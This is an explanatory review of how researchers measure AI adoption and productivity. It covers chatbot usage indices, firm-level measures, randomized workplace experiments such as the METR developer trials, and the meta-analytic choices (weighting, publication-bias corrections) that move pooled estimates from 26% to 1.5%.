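AI companies can directly observe how people use their products, which surveys cannot. Anthropic analyzes conversations with its chatbot Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index. The September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), used an AI model to sort a million conversations by the O\*NET task they most resembled. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the conversations, and education 12%.

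They also classified conversations as automation, when the user hands over a task, perhaps with some feedback, or augmentation, when the user learns from Claude, works through a task with it or asks it to check something. The share of conversations in which the user simply delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half in the chatbot. So whether AI seems to replace workers or assist them depends partly on which of a company's products researchers study.

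To compare countries, Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Singapore scored 4.57 and India 0.27. The index covers only Claude, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT will score low however much AI they use.

The logs also record what a conversation is about but not who is having it, so a student's Python homework can look like a programmer's work. They give only shares of the total, which can fall even as use grows. Management tasks fell from 5% to 3% of conversations between the first edition and September 2025, but managers may well have been using Claude more than before. The results also depend on which model sorts the conversations. When the team sorted the same conversations with an older version of Claude, automation came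 to 45% instead of 49%.

Outsiders can't replicate these analyses because the conversations are private. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, instead used a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who had received free access in exchange for sharing them. They judged 47% of the English conversations relevant to work and matched each of those with up to three O\*NET tasks. Like Anthropic, they found heavy use in computing and little in law. But they found AI use in at least three quarters of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations, compared with 4% in an earlier Anthropic study.

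It is hard to say which figure is more accurate. Both teams count a task only if it appears in a minimum number of conversations, so a larger collection will capture more rare tasks. Somerstep and colleagues lowered the minimum to allow for their smaller collection, but such adjustments are inexact, and many of their conversations involve old models.

In a March 2026 report, Anthropic also combines its usage logs with O\*NET and the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains the weighting. A task that LLMs could speed up, and that people already use Claude for, gets half weight if they use Claude only as an assistant, and more weight the more they automate. This is better than pure guesswork about what AI could do, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns against treating such a hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption,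 because the theoretical score is part of it.

### The same firms, opposite conclusions

*Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) organizes the measures of AI in firms and argues that different datasets describe different things and can therefore lead to different conclusions. One distinction is between inventing AI and using it. A firm's patents may not show how much it uses AI, since a chip designer with hundreds of AI patents may do its accounts without AI, and an accounting firm that uses chatbots widely may never patent anything.

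Babina also separates firms that build their own AI capability from those that outsource it. Résumés and job advertisements can identify firms that build their own, while surveys or purchasing records are better for identifying firms that outsource.

What firms do with AI can differ from what investors believe they do. Researchers can measure those beliefs through share prices or through what executives tell investors. In Goldman's tracker, more than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, mentioned AI and labor together when they discussed their third-quarter results. Some of these companies are surely reorganizing their work around AI, but others may mention it only because investors want to hear about it.

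An invented example shows how much the choice of AI measure can change a result. An insurer gives chatbots to all 5,000 of its employees but hires no AI specialists. A machinery maker of the same size bans chatbots in its offices but employs 100 AI engineers to design self-adjusting equipment for customers. Over three years, output per worker rises by 2% at the insurer and 6% at the machinery maker.

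Suppose a machinery maker builds AI but its staff don't use it, while an insurer's staff use AI but the company doesn't build it. The machinery maker's productivity grows 4 percentage points faster. A researcher using résumé data would classify the machinery maker as the AI firm and find that AI goes with higher productivity growth. A researcher who surveys employees about their use of AI would classify the insurer as the AI firm and find the opposite. Both would have handled the data correctly, but they would have measured different things. A reviewer who treated both results as measures of "AI adoption" and averaged them would report an effect of zero.

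## Productivity in experiments: speed, quantity and quality

Even in a randomized experiment, the result depends on which measure of productivity the researchers choose. A tool can speed up work while leaving its quality unchanged or lowering it. Two researchers can also report very different gains from identical data if they calculate the gain differently.

### How results become percentages

The simplest measure is the time taken to finish a fixed task. Researchers divide the average time with AI by the average time without it and subtract one. If a writer needs 30 minutes for a press release without a chatbot and 18 minutes with one, the result is 18/30 − 1 = −0.4, a 40% reduction in time. The same change raises the writer's output per hour by 67%, from 2 press releases to 3.33.

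If the time a task takes falls by a share *s*, output per hour rises by 1/(1 − *s*) − 1. The two percentages are close for small savings (5% less time means 5.3% more output) but not for large ones (80% less time means 400% more output). In logarithms, the two changes are the same size. A 40% time saving multiplies time by 0.6 and output per hour by about 1.67, and the natural logarithms of these numbers are −0.51 and +0.51. Researchers often calculate in logarithms but convert the result back into a percentage for readers, so it again matters whether they report time or output.

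The conversion also assumes that the writer spends the 12 free minutes on more press releases, but people may do something else. In an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, workers at 66 large companies got Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email (31% less), but the number of documents workers produced didn't change.

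Counting finished work, such as support issues resolved per hour, measures output directly, but the counts are comparable only if the items stay the same size. AI can pad code with extra lines, and Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that developers can also split one job into several. At Anthropic, for example, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the research organization METR, argues that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and counting code can't show whether the assumption holds.

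Quality is usually measured by a grade, and a percentage change in a grade depends on where the scale starts. Going from 4 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 is a rise of 25%. If the same scale ran from 1 to 11, the same improvement would go from 5 to 6, a rise of 20%. Many researchers therefore report the improvement in standard deviations, which compare it with the usual spread of grades among the participants. The result then depends on the sample instead, because the same improvement looks larger when participants perform similarly.

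Graders can also prefer worse answers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic work tasks. Some had a task that suited GPT-4, and others had one of similar difficulty that did not. On the unsuitable task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to make the correct recommendation than those without it, yet their answers got higher marks for quality.

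The measured percentage increase in sales depends heavily on what the control group was offered. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions on a large online retail platform. It raised spending by 27 cents per person, or 16.3%, but the control group received only an automatic message that no customer service was available, so this figure shows the value of having any service at all. A further experiment comes closer to measuring what AI adds to an existing service. Shoppers served by the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those served by humans alone, although the evidence for this difference is weaker.

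### The early experiments that reviews lean on

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports what is probably the best-known experiment. They asked 453 college-educated professionals to do writing tasks from their own occupations, such as short reports and delicate emails, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Half, chosen at random, got ChatGPT. That group finished in 40% less time than the other half, and graders scored their work about 18% higher.

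Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as a company rolled out a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested replies during chats. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more, while the most experienced agents gained little and the quality of their work slipped slightly. Agents who followed the suggestions more often also learned faster, and their improvement was evident even when the tool was unavailable.

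In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The companies gave a random subset of 4,867 software developers an assistant that suggested how to complete the code they were typing. Developers who used it completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. That estimate is far less precise than its two decimals suggest, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The result also depends on the measure. Developers made 14% more code updates and compiled their code 38% more often, although compiling more often hardly counts as output.

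These results are good evidence about the older tools they tested, which were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and a tool that completed lines of code, but current AI agents take on whole programming tasks.

### METR's slowdown and what came after

A 2025 trial by METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, got attention because it found that AI slowed developers down rather than speeding them up. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, wordier code or smaller tasks couldn't inflate the result. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

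The tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a wide confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that many of the likely causes of the slowdown are specific to the setting, where the developers knew their projects very well and the projects had strict standards.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger reductions than the developers did.

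The measured times were also self-reported, since the developers recorded how long they spent on each task. They had far more trouble estimating how long the same task would have taken if they had used AI when they hadn't, or worked without it when they had. Nobody experiences both versions of a task, so a person's sense of AI's effect is always partly a guess.

The finding is well known, but there is little evidence on how often people make this mistake. METR says it knows of no other study that compared developers' own estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The 40-point error comes from 16 developers using tools from early 2025.

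METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

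METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

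Withholding tasks from an experiment can badly distort the measured average time saving. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 90% on two of them and by 5% on the rest. The true average saving is 22%. If the developer withholds those two tasks because they would be painful without AI, the measured saving is 5%.

There is some evidence that developers in the experiment could roughly pick out such tasks, even if they misjudged how much AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

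METR has since tried cheaper methods. In one exploratory study, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

A survey METR (2026) published in May suggests one reason for the caution. METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project didn't need one.

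The 19% slowdown is out of date as a finding about current AI. METR now thinks developers are probably faster with AI, but it has no reliable estimate of how much faster.

### Laboratory and field ranges

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the experiments available by September 2025. They put the usual productivity gains at 20 to 60% in controlled studies and 15 to 30% in most field experiments.

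Peng and colleagues report one of the largest time savings among the laboratory experiments. They had 95 freelance programmers build a simple web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most software development and probably resembles a lot of code in the AI's training data.

The table shows some of the main results on both scales. The researchers reported the figures in bold, and the others follow from those if working hours stay the same.

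| Experiment | Setting | Time per task | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, coding exercise | Laboratory | **−56%** | +126% |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | Laboratory | **−40%** | +67% |
| Cui and colleagues, coding | Field | −21% | **+26%** |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, support | Field | −13% | **+15%** |
| Becker and colleagues, coding | Field | **+19%** | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | Field | **−18%** | +22% |

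The best-known laboratory results are reductions in time, while the two main positive field results are increases in output. The gap between laboratory and field is wider when both are expressed as output, because a time saving of 20 to 60% corresponds to 25 to 150% more output per hour.

Both ranges describe the studies that found gains better than they describe the full set. In one of the review's laboratory experiments, Kim and Moon found that ChatGPT lowered Korean students' scores on a mathematics task. Even less evidence supports the field range. The review tabulates five randomized or similar field experiments. The support study and the developer trials fall within 15 to 30%, and the 31% saving on email is close. In the fourth, Otis and colleagues gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser and found no significant effect on average. The fifth, on telemarketing, had mixed results.

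Newer papers on field experiments add several results below the range and help explain why gains shrink outside the laboratory. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which in early 2024 gave about half of 5,940 fairly new customer-service agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%.

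This is partly because agents often ignored the tool. On an average day they used a suggestion in fewer than three chats out of ten, and 18% of agents never used one. Because Alibaba assigned access at random, Ni and colleagues could estimate the effect of using the tool, roughly by dividing the effect of access by the share of chats in which agents used it. They estimate that use reduced the time to identify the problem by 27.6% and the length of the chat by 4.1%.

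The remaining difference arises because the tool affects only a small part of the job. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes. An experiment that timed only that first step would have found a time saving of more than a quarter, well within the range of laboratory results.

The results for quality were also mixed. Customers gave slightly higher ratings when agents had the assistant, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

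The effect of AI also depends on the tools people already have. In many laboratory experiments the control group starts from a blank page, whereas Alibaba's agents could already search a library of ready-made replies, so the AI had less to add. Fang and colleagues give the same explanation for the differences among the seven uses of AI they tested on the retail platform in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot, which replaced an automatic refusal, had the largest effect on sales. Better translation of search queries, where an ordinary system already existed, raised sales by 2.9%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. Personalized messages to shoppers' phones (+1.6%) and rewritten titles for Google advertisements (−4.5%) had no statistically clear effect. For the other two uses, the platform supplied only its own estimates of different outcomes: sellers won 15% more payment disputes,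 and live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

These sales figures aren't directly comparable with gains in writing speed, because a worker can write a product description in half the time without increasing demand for the product. Fang and colleagues found that AI made shoppers more likely to buy something but didn't change how much each buyer spent. Returns and ratings got no worse, so there is no sign that AI led shoppers to buy things they regretted.

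### Who gains most

A common conclusion from the early experiments is that AI helps weaker workers most. On the task that suited GPT-4, the consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and the others by 17%. Less experienced developers gained more in the three company trials, as did novices in customer support. Choi and colleagues found the same for weaker law students on legal writing.

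Less productive workers can gain more in percentage terms even as the gap between them and more productive workers widens. If one support agent goes from 10 resolved issues a day to 13 and another from 20 to 24, the first gains 30% and the second 20%, but the gap between them grows from 10 issues to 11. Whether AI appears to narrow the gap can therefore depend on whether researchers compare percentage gains or absolute output.

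On simple tasks, the gap between weaker and stronger workers may also narrow because people submit the AI's output unchanged, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting". If two writers whose own work would earn 4 and 7 points out of 10 both hand in a chatbot's text worth 8, the weaker writer gains four points, the stronger one gains one, and the gap disappears, although neither has become a better writer. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, where ChatGPT halved the initial inequality between participants, more than two thirds of those with access submitted its text without changing it.

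*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly in an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. It split them into two groups by education, with the cutoff at half of a post-secondary degree. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, along with a report to analyze, and had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

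Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834. This closed about three quarters of the gap, leaving a difference of 0.139 standard deviations. An AI model graded the answers and might have favored AI-assisted prose. However, models from other companies gave similar grades, and so did two economics students who marked a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI.

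Cruces and colleagues then asked everyone about the task again, without the assistant. Those who had used AI understood the problem no worse than those who had worked alone, which suggests that they had not merely pasted its answers. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations, but a gap of 0.200 remained between the education groups among AI users. In the chat logs, heavy use of the assistant went with good answers even among people who put in little effort, but only those who combined heavy use with sustained effort did much better afterwards. Pasting was therefore enough to do well on the task but not to learn much from it. Because people chose how hard to work, some of the difference in later performance may reflect other traits of people who make an effort.

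By contrast, Haslberger and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved everyone's work among 1,041 adults in the United Kingdom without narrowing the differences between education groups. The two findings can be reconciled because, as Cruces and colleagues point out, education made no difference to performance on the British tasks without AI, so there was no gap for ChatGPT to close.

The pattern reverses in several settings where users have to judge the AI's advice. In the Kenyan experiment, entrepreneurs who had been doing well increased their revenue by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, but weaker entrepreneurs tended to act on generic advice such as cutting prices, while stronger ones picked out ideas that fitted their business, such as a better detergent for a car wash. In a debating competition,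 only the best students benefited from ChatGPT. On the Korean mathematics task, the weakest students lost most because they couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues first grouped the experiments by whether their tasks were simple or complex, but concluded that ambiguity matters more than complexity. AI can still help weaker workers catch up on a hard task if the goal is clear. The evidence is limited because over 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks.

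How a firm divides the work can also determine who benefits. In Jia and colleagues' telemarketing study, a chatbot made the first contact and passed only interested customers to sales agents. Skilled agents did better with more time for persuasion. Less skilled agents became slower because the easy part of their job was gone and the remaining customers were harder to serve. In customer support, where the AI assisted agents throughout the chat, novices gained most.

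At Alibaba, the weakest customer service agents improved most with an AI assistant, while the best fifth got worse. The top agents' customers gave lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem. Agents handle two or three chats at once, and the top ones spent longer away from a chat when they used the assistant, which may have disrupted a routine that worked. All of the agents studied had less than a year's experience, so the finding may not apply to more experienced agents.

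"Weaker" can also mean less skilled at using AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject, either with an LLM or with traditional materials. How well participants could get useful answers out of the model, filter them and check them predicted how much they gained from AI, while their grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. The OECD (2025) likewise lists the ability to evaluate AI's output among the conditions for any gain. In Anand and Idan's study, results varied less among participants who were given a conceptual map of the subject, so a firm may be able to reduce these differences by giving people more structure to work with.

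## Combining the experiments into one number

Suppose three experiments find that AI raises output by 30%, 20% and 1%, with standard errors of 10, 5 and 0.5 percentage points. The simple average is 17%. The traditional precision-weighted average, which gives more weight to results with smaller standard errors, is about 1.3%. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about why the results differ. The same choice changes the best-known average of AI's effect on productivity from 26% to 1.5%.

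### A common scale

Before averaging, analysts have to express every result in the same unit. Coupé and Wu mainly use percentage changes, which they calculate by dividing the difference AI made by the level without AI. Five extra lines of code on top of 50 become a 10% increase, and so does an extra half point for a story that would have scored 5. Percentages are easy to read, but averaging them means treating 10% more code and a 10% better story as the same gain in productivity.

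Coupé and Wu divide the standard error by the same baseline. They acknowledge that this ignores the chance error in the baseline, so the standard errors are somewhat too small.

Maier and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference in standard deviations. For two separate groups of people, the formula is:

*g* = *J* × (average with AI − average without AI) / *SD*

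*SD* is the typical spread of results within the two groups. *J* = 1 − 3/(4 × *df* − 1) corrects for the overestimation of effects in small samples, where *df* is the number of participants minus two. If 20 people with AI score 5 on average, 20 people without it score 4, and the standard deviation is 2, then *J* is 0.98 and *g* is 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user does better than about 69% of the people without AI.

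Readers can't convert *g* into a percentage without knowing how large the standard deviation is relative to the average. If the standard deviation of programmers' completion times is half the average, a *g* of 0.33 means AI cuts the average time by about 17%. If it is a fifth of the average, the same *g* means a cut of about 7%.

Some papers report neither averages nor spreads. For these, analysts can start from the *t* statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and compute Fisher's *Z*:

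*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

*Z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

Here *r* is a partial correlation, which measures how closely AI use and output move together after researchers control for other variables. Using this scale as well let Coupé and Wu include 1,934 estimates instead of 1,161. But *Z* is a poor measure of practical size. A *t* of 2.5 gives a *Z* of 0.25 with 100 degrees of freedom but only 0.025 with 10,000.

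### Weights and models

In the traditional fixed-effect model, the weight of each result *y* is one divided by its squared standard error:

*w*ᵢ = 1 / *SE*ᵢ²

average = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

The three experiments get weights of 0.01, 0.04 and 4, so the average is (0.01 × 30 + 0.04 × 20 + 4 × 1) / 4.05, or 1.26%. This would be the best estimate if all three had measured the same true effect and differed only by chance. But the gap between 20% and 1% is almost four times its standard error, which chance rarely produces. More likely, the experiments involved different tasks or people, and AI helped more in some cases than in others.

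The random-effects model allows for this. It assumes that each experiment has its own true effect, and that these true effects vary around a mean with a variance of τ² (tau squared). The weights become:

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (*SE*ᵢ² + τ²)

Analysts estimate τ² from how much more the results vary than their standard errors would predict. For the three experiments, a standard formula gives 208, so true effects typically lie about 14 points (√208) from the mean. Adding 208 to every squared standard error makes the weights much more equal.

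| Experiment | Result | Standard error (points) | Weight, simple average | Weight, fixed-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 | 33% | 0.2% | 26% |
| B | 20% | 5 | 33% | 1.0% | 35% |
| C | 1% | 0.5 | 33% | 98.8% | 39% |
| **Average** | | | **17.0%** | **1.3%** | **15.2%** |

The usual measure of heterogeneity is *I*², the share of the variance in results that comes from real differences instead of chance:

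*I*² = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here *s*², the squared standard error of a typical study, is about 20, so *I*² is 208/228, or 91%. Readers need τ to see how much the effects differ, because *I*² can be near 100% even when they differ little. Three very large experiments that found 10%, 11% and 12%, with standard errors of 0.05 points, would have an *I*² above 99%, even though any manager would treat the results as the same.

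Both models treat all estimates as independent, which is wrong when one paper supplies dozens of them. If the team behind the 30% result had reported it in eight nearly identical versions, the simple average of the ten estimates would be 26%, although nobody had run another experiment. A three-level model deals with this by separating differences between studies from differences within them:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

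Estimate *i* from study *j* is the sum of the overall mean (μ), a difference specific to the study (*u*), a difference specific to that estimate within the study (*v*), and chance error (*e*). The eight versions share the same *u*, so together they get little more weight than a single estimate would.

Coupé and Wu's preferred version also allows the chance errors within a study to be correlated, since the estimates often come from the same participants. They had to set this correlation themselves and chose 0.2, which usually gave the best fit.

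### From 26.2% to 1.5% with the same data

The table gives Coupé and Wu's averages of 1,161 percentage estimates from 41 studies, with standard errors in parentheses. The last two columns are corrected for publication bias.

| Model | No correction | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% (7.3) | 9.3% (10.8) | 25.0% (6.7) |
| Fixed-effect | 1.5% (0.1) | 1.4% (0.1) | 1.5% (0.1) |
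| Random-effects | 18.9% (3.3) | 7.3% (3.8) | 17.7% (3.2) |
| Three-level | 20.4% (3.5) | 8.2% (3.7) | 18.9% (3.1) |
| Three-level, correlated errors (preferred) | 16.7% (2.9) | 7.4% (2.8) | 16.7% (2.8) |

The fixed-effect average has by far the smallest standard error, but only because it assumes that AI has the same effect everywhere. An *I*² of 99.9% makes that assumption untenable, and Coupé and Wu reject it. They choose among the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes complexity. Lower is better, and their preferred model, which produces the headline figure of 17%, scores 33.4, compared with 506.7 for random effects.

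The estimates vary widely. Their median is 14.7%, and 83% are positive. Capping the most extreme 1% at each end barely changes the results, so a few outliers don't explain the average.

Twenty of the 45 studies state a percentage change in the abstract, and those figures average about 33%, twice the pooled estimate, so anyone who reads only the abstracts will get a more favorable impression. The gap may be partly because researchers who find no clear effect have no striking percentage to put in the abstract.

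### Two corrections for publication bias

Suppose AI really raises output by 10%. An experiment with a standard error of 1 point will almost always produce a statistically significant result, but one with a standard error of 10 points needs an estimate of about 20% to reach significance. If researchers publish only significant results, the imprecise studies in print will exaggerate the effect. One sign of this is that less precise studies report larger effects. Coupé and Wu found this pattern when they plotted their estimates against precision.

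The precision-effect test (PET) fits a straight line to this pattern:

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × *SE*

The intercept β₀ is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. In the preferred model it is 7.4%, and the slope is about 1.5. The line predicts an effect of about 10% for a study with a standard error of 2 points, and 22% or 23% for one with a standard error of 10.

The second correction, the precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE), replaces the standard error with its square:

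estimate = β₀ + β₁ × *SE*²

This produces a curve that is nearly flat for precise studies and then gets steeper. The reasoning is that when AI has a real effect, precise studies will usually find it and get published anyway, so selection distorts them very little and a straight line would correct too much. *Meta-regression approximations to reduce publication selection bias* (Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2014) derived PEESE and found that it usually had the smallest bias of the methods compared. The paper also proposed a rule for combining the two corrections. An analyst first runs PET to see whether any effect remains, then reports the PEESE estimate if the intercept differs significantly from zero and the PET estimate if it doesn't.

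Coupé and Wu follow this rule. Since 7.4% is significantly different from zero, they move on to PEESE and get 16.7%, the same as with no correction. Their PEESE curve is so flat that a standard error of 10 points adds only 0.6 points to the predicted effect.

Under this rule, a slightly smaller PET estimate would have cut the headline figure by more than two thirds. If the PET intercept had been 5% with the same standard error, it would not have been significant, and the headline figure would have been 5%.

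It is also awkward that the AIC, which Coupé and Wu use to choose their model, favors PET over PEESE. It is lower with PET in all five models, and in the preferred model it is −71.2 with PET and 10.1 with PEESE. The slope in the preferred PET model is more than five times its standard error, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there is little evidence of publication bias as a major factor.

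There are still good reasons not to settle on 7.4%. A close fit can't show why imprecise studies report larger effects. Small experiments often use short, well-defined tasks, on which AI may really help more. The percentage scale can also create the pattern, even if researchers publish every result. Analysts divide both the estimate and its standard error by the baseline, so a low baseline makes both larger.

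The pattern nearly disappears with Fisher's *Z*, which doesn't involve dividing by a baseline. In the best-fitting model, PET lowers the average only from 0.109 to 0.093, and the slope is not significant. This is probably the best argument for Coupé and Wu's higher figure, although a *Z* of 0.1 only just counts as a small effect by the cutoffs they cite.

Methodologists disagree about the corrections. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that PET-PEESE can add substantial bias where there was none. Both methods remain in wide use, according to *Notes on regression adjustment for selectively reported results in meta-analysis* (2026).

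Readers of later work may not know that Coupé and Wu had a choice between PET and PEESE results. In their survey, Carbonara and Santarelli report that the average gain falls to around 7–10% after correction for publication bias. That range fits the PET results, apart from the fixed-effect one, but they do not mention that Coupé and Wu went on to PEESE and kept 17%.

If Acemoglu had used 16.7% instead of 27%, his average cost saving would have fallen from about 15% to 9.5%. With 7.4%, it would have been about 4%. The data don't clearly favor 16.7% or 7.4%, so a careful forecaster would try both.

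Coupé and Wu also tried to explain why the estimates differ. Holding other study characteristics at their averages, they estimate a gain of 22.5% for quantity, which includes speed, and 8.0% for quality. Only the quantity gain is significantly different from zero, but the gap of 14.5 points between the two has a standard error of 10.5, so it could be due to chance. The estimates therefore don't establish that AI makes people faster but not better. On the *Z* scale, quantity and quality hardly differ.

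The other characteristics they tested were whether the study was an experiment, whether it concerned software and whether the tool was ChatGPT. These explain little of the variation in percentage gains either. On the *Z* scale, however, experiments show a stronger link between AI and productivity than quasi-experiments, by about 0.08.

### Programming: large gains in the laboratory, unclear ones elsewhere

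Results can vary widely even among studies of a single occupation. Maier and colleagues covered only programming, and their *I*² for productivity is still 99%. Their 23 studies supply 27 effect sizes, 16 on productivity and 11 on learning. The pooled effect on productivity is *g* = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58).

The setting explains about 36% of the heterogeneity. The average effect is 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two are not significantly different from zero.

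But all seven laboratory studies timed a task, while five of the seven field studies counted commits or lines of code, so some of the gap may come from the difference in measures.

Study quality complicates the comparison further. Two raters judged each result's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in the study's design or conduct had distorted it. They put 16 of the 27 results (59.3%) in the higher-risk group and gave none the best possible rating. Many researchers had not registered their plans in advance. In some studies, the same people worked both with and without AI, and the researchers didn't account for what participants carried over from one round to the next.

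The productivity results with a lower risk of bias average 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest. Maier and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089), but it is large enough to matter if real. In their list of studies, all the laboratory results are in the higher-risk group and all six lower-risk results come from the field. So nobody can tell from these data whether laboratory gains are larger because the tasks are simpler or because the studies are weaker.

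No single study accounts for the positive average, which stayed between 0.24 and 0.38 when the team left out one study at a time. As in Coupé and Wu's data, less precise studies reported larger effects. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from a lopsided plot, found none missing. Maier and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect real differences between studies.

They also added the studies one by one in order of publication and found that the average stayed about the same, although AI models improved greatly over the period. They suggest that the models' capability may therefore not be the main driver of productivity gains. The evidence for this is weak. Six of the nine productivity studies that name the underlying model used GPT-3 or its coding offshoot Codex. The settings of the studies also changed. The three from 2022 and 2023 all took place in laboratories,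 while three of the four from 2025 examined open-source projects, where measured effects are smaller. This change could have offset any gains from better models.

The pooled effect on learning is 0.14, with a confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.47, but this averages two kinds of exam. Students who had studied with AI did much better than the control group when they could use it during the exam (*g* = 0.76), and there was no clear difference when they could not (*g* = −0.06). The first result mostly shows that AI helps people answer exam questions, so the second is the one to use, rather than the pooled figure, for judging whether students learn more with AI.

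### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

AutoAnalysis, the self-updating meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, is far larger, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. It covers a wide range of tasks, including many outside paid work. People with AI did better than people alone by *g* = 0.53 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it.

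In 54 of the experiments, researchers also tested the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues used 171 effect sizes from these experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did worse (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). So in these experiments AI usually helped people do better than they did alone, but the better of the two would have done better still without the other.

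An older meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found the same pattern. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

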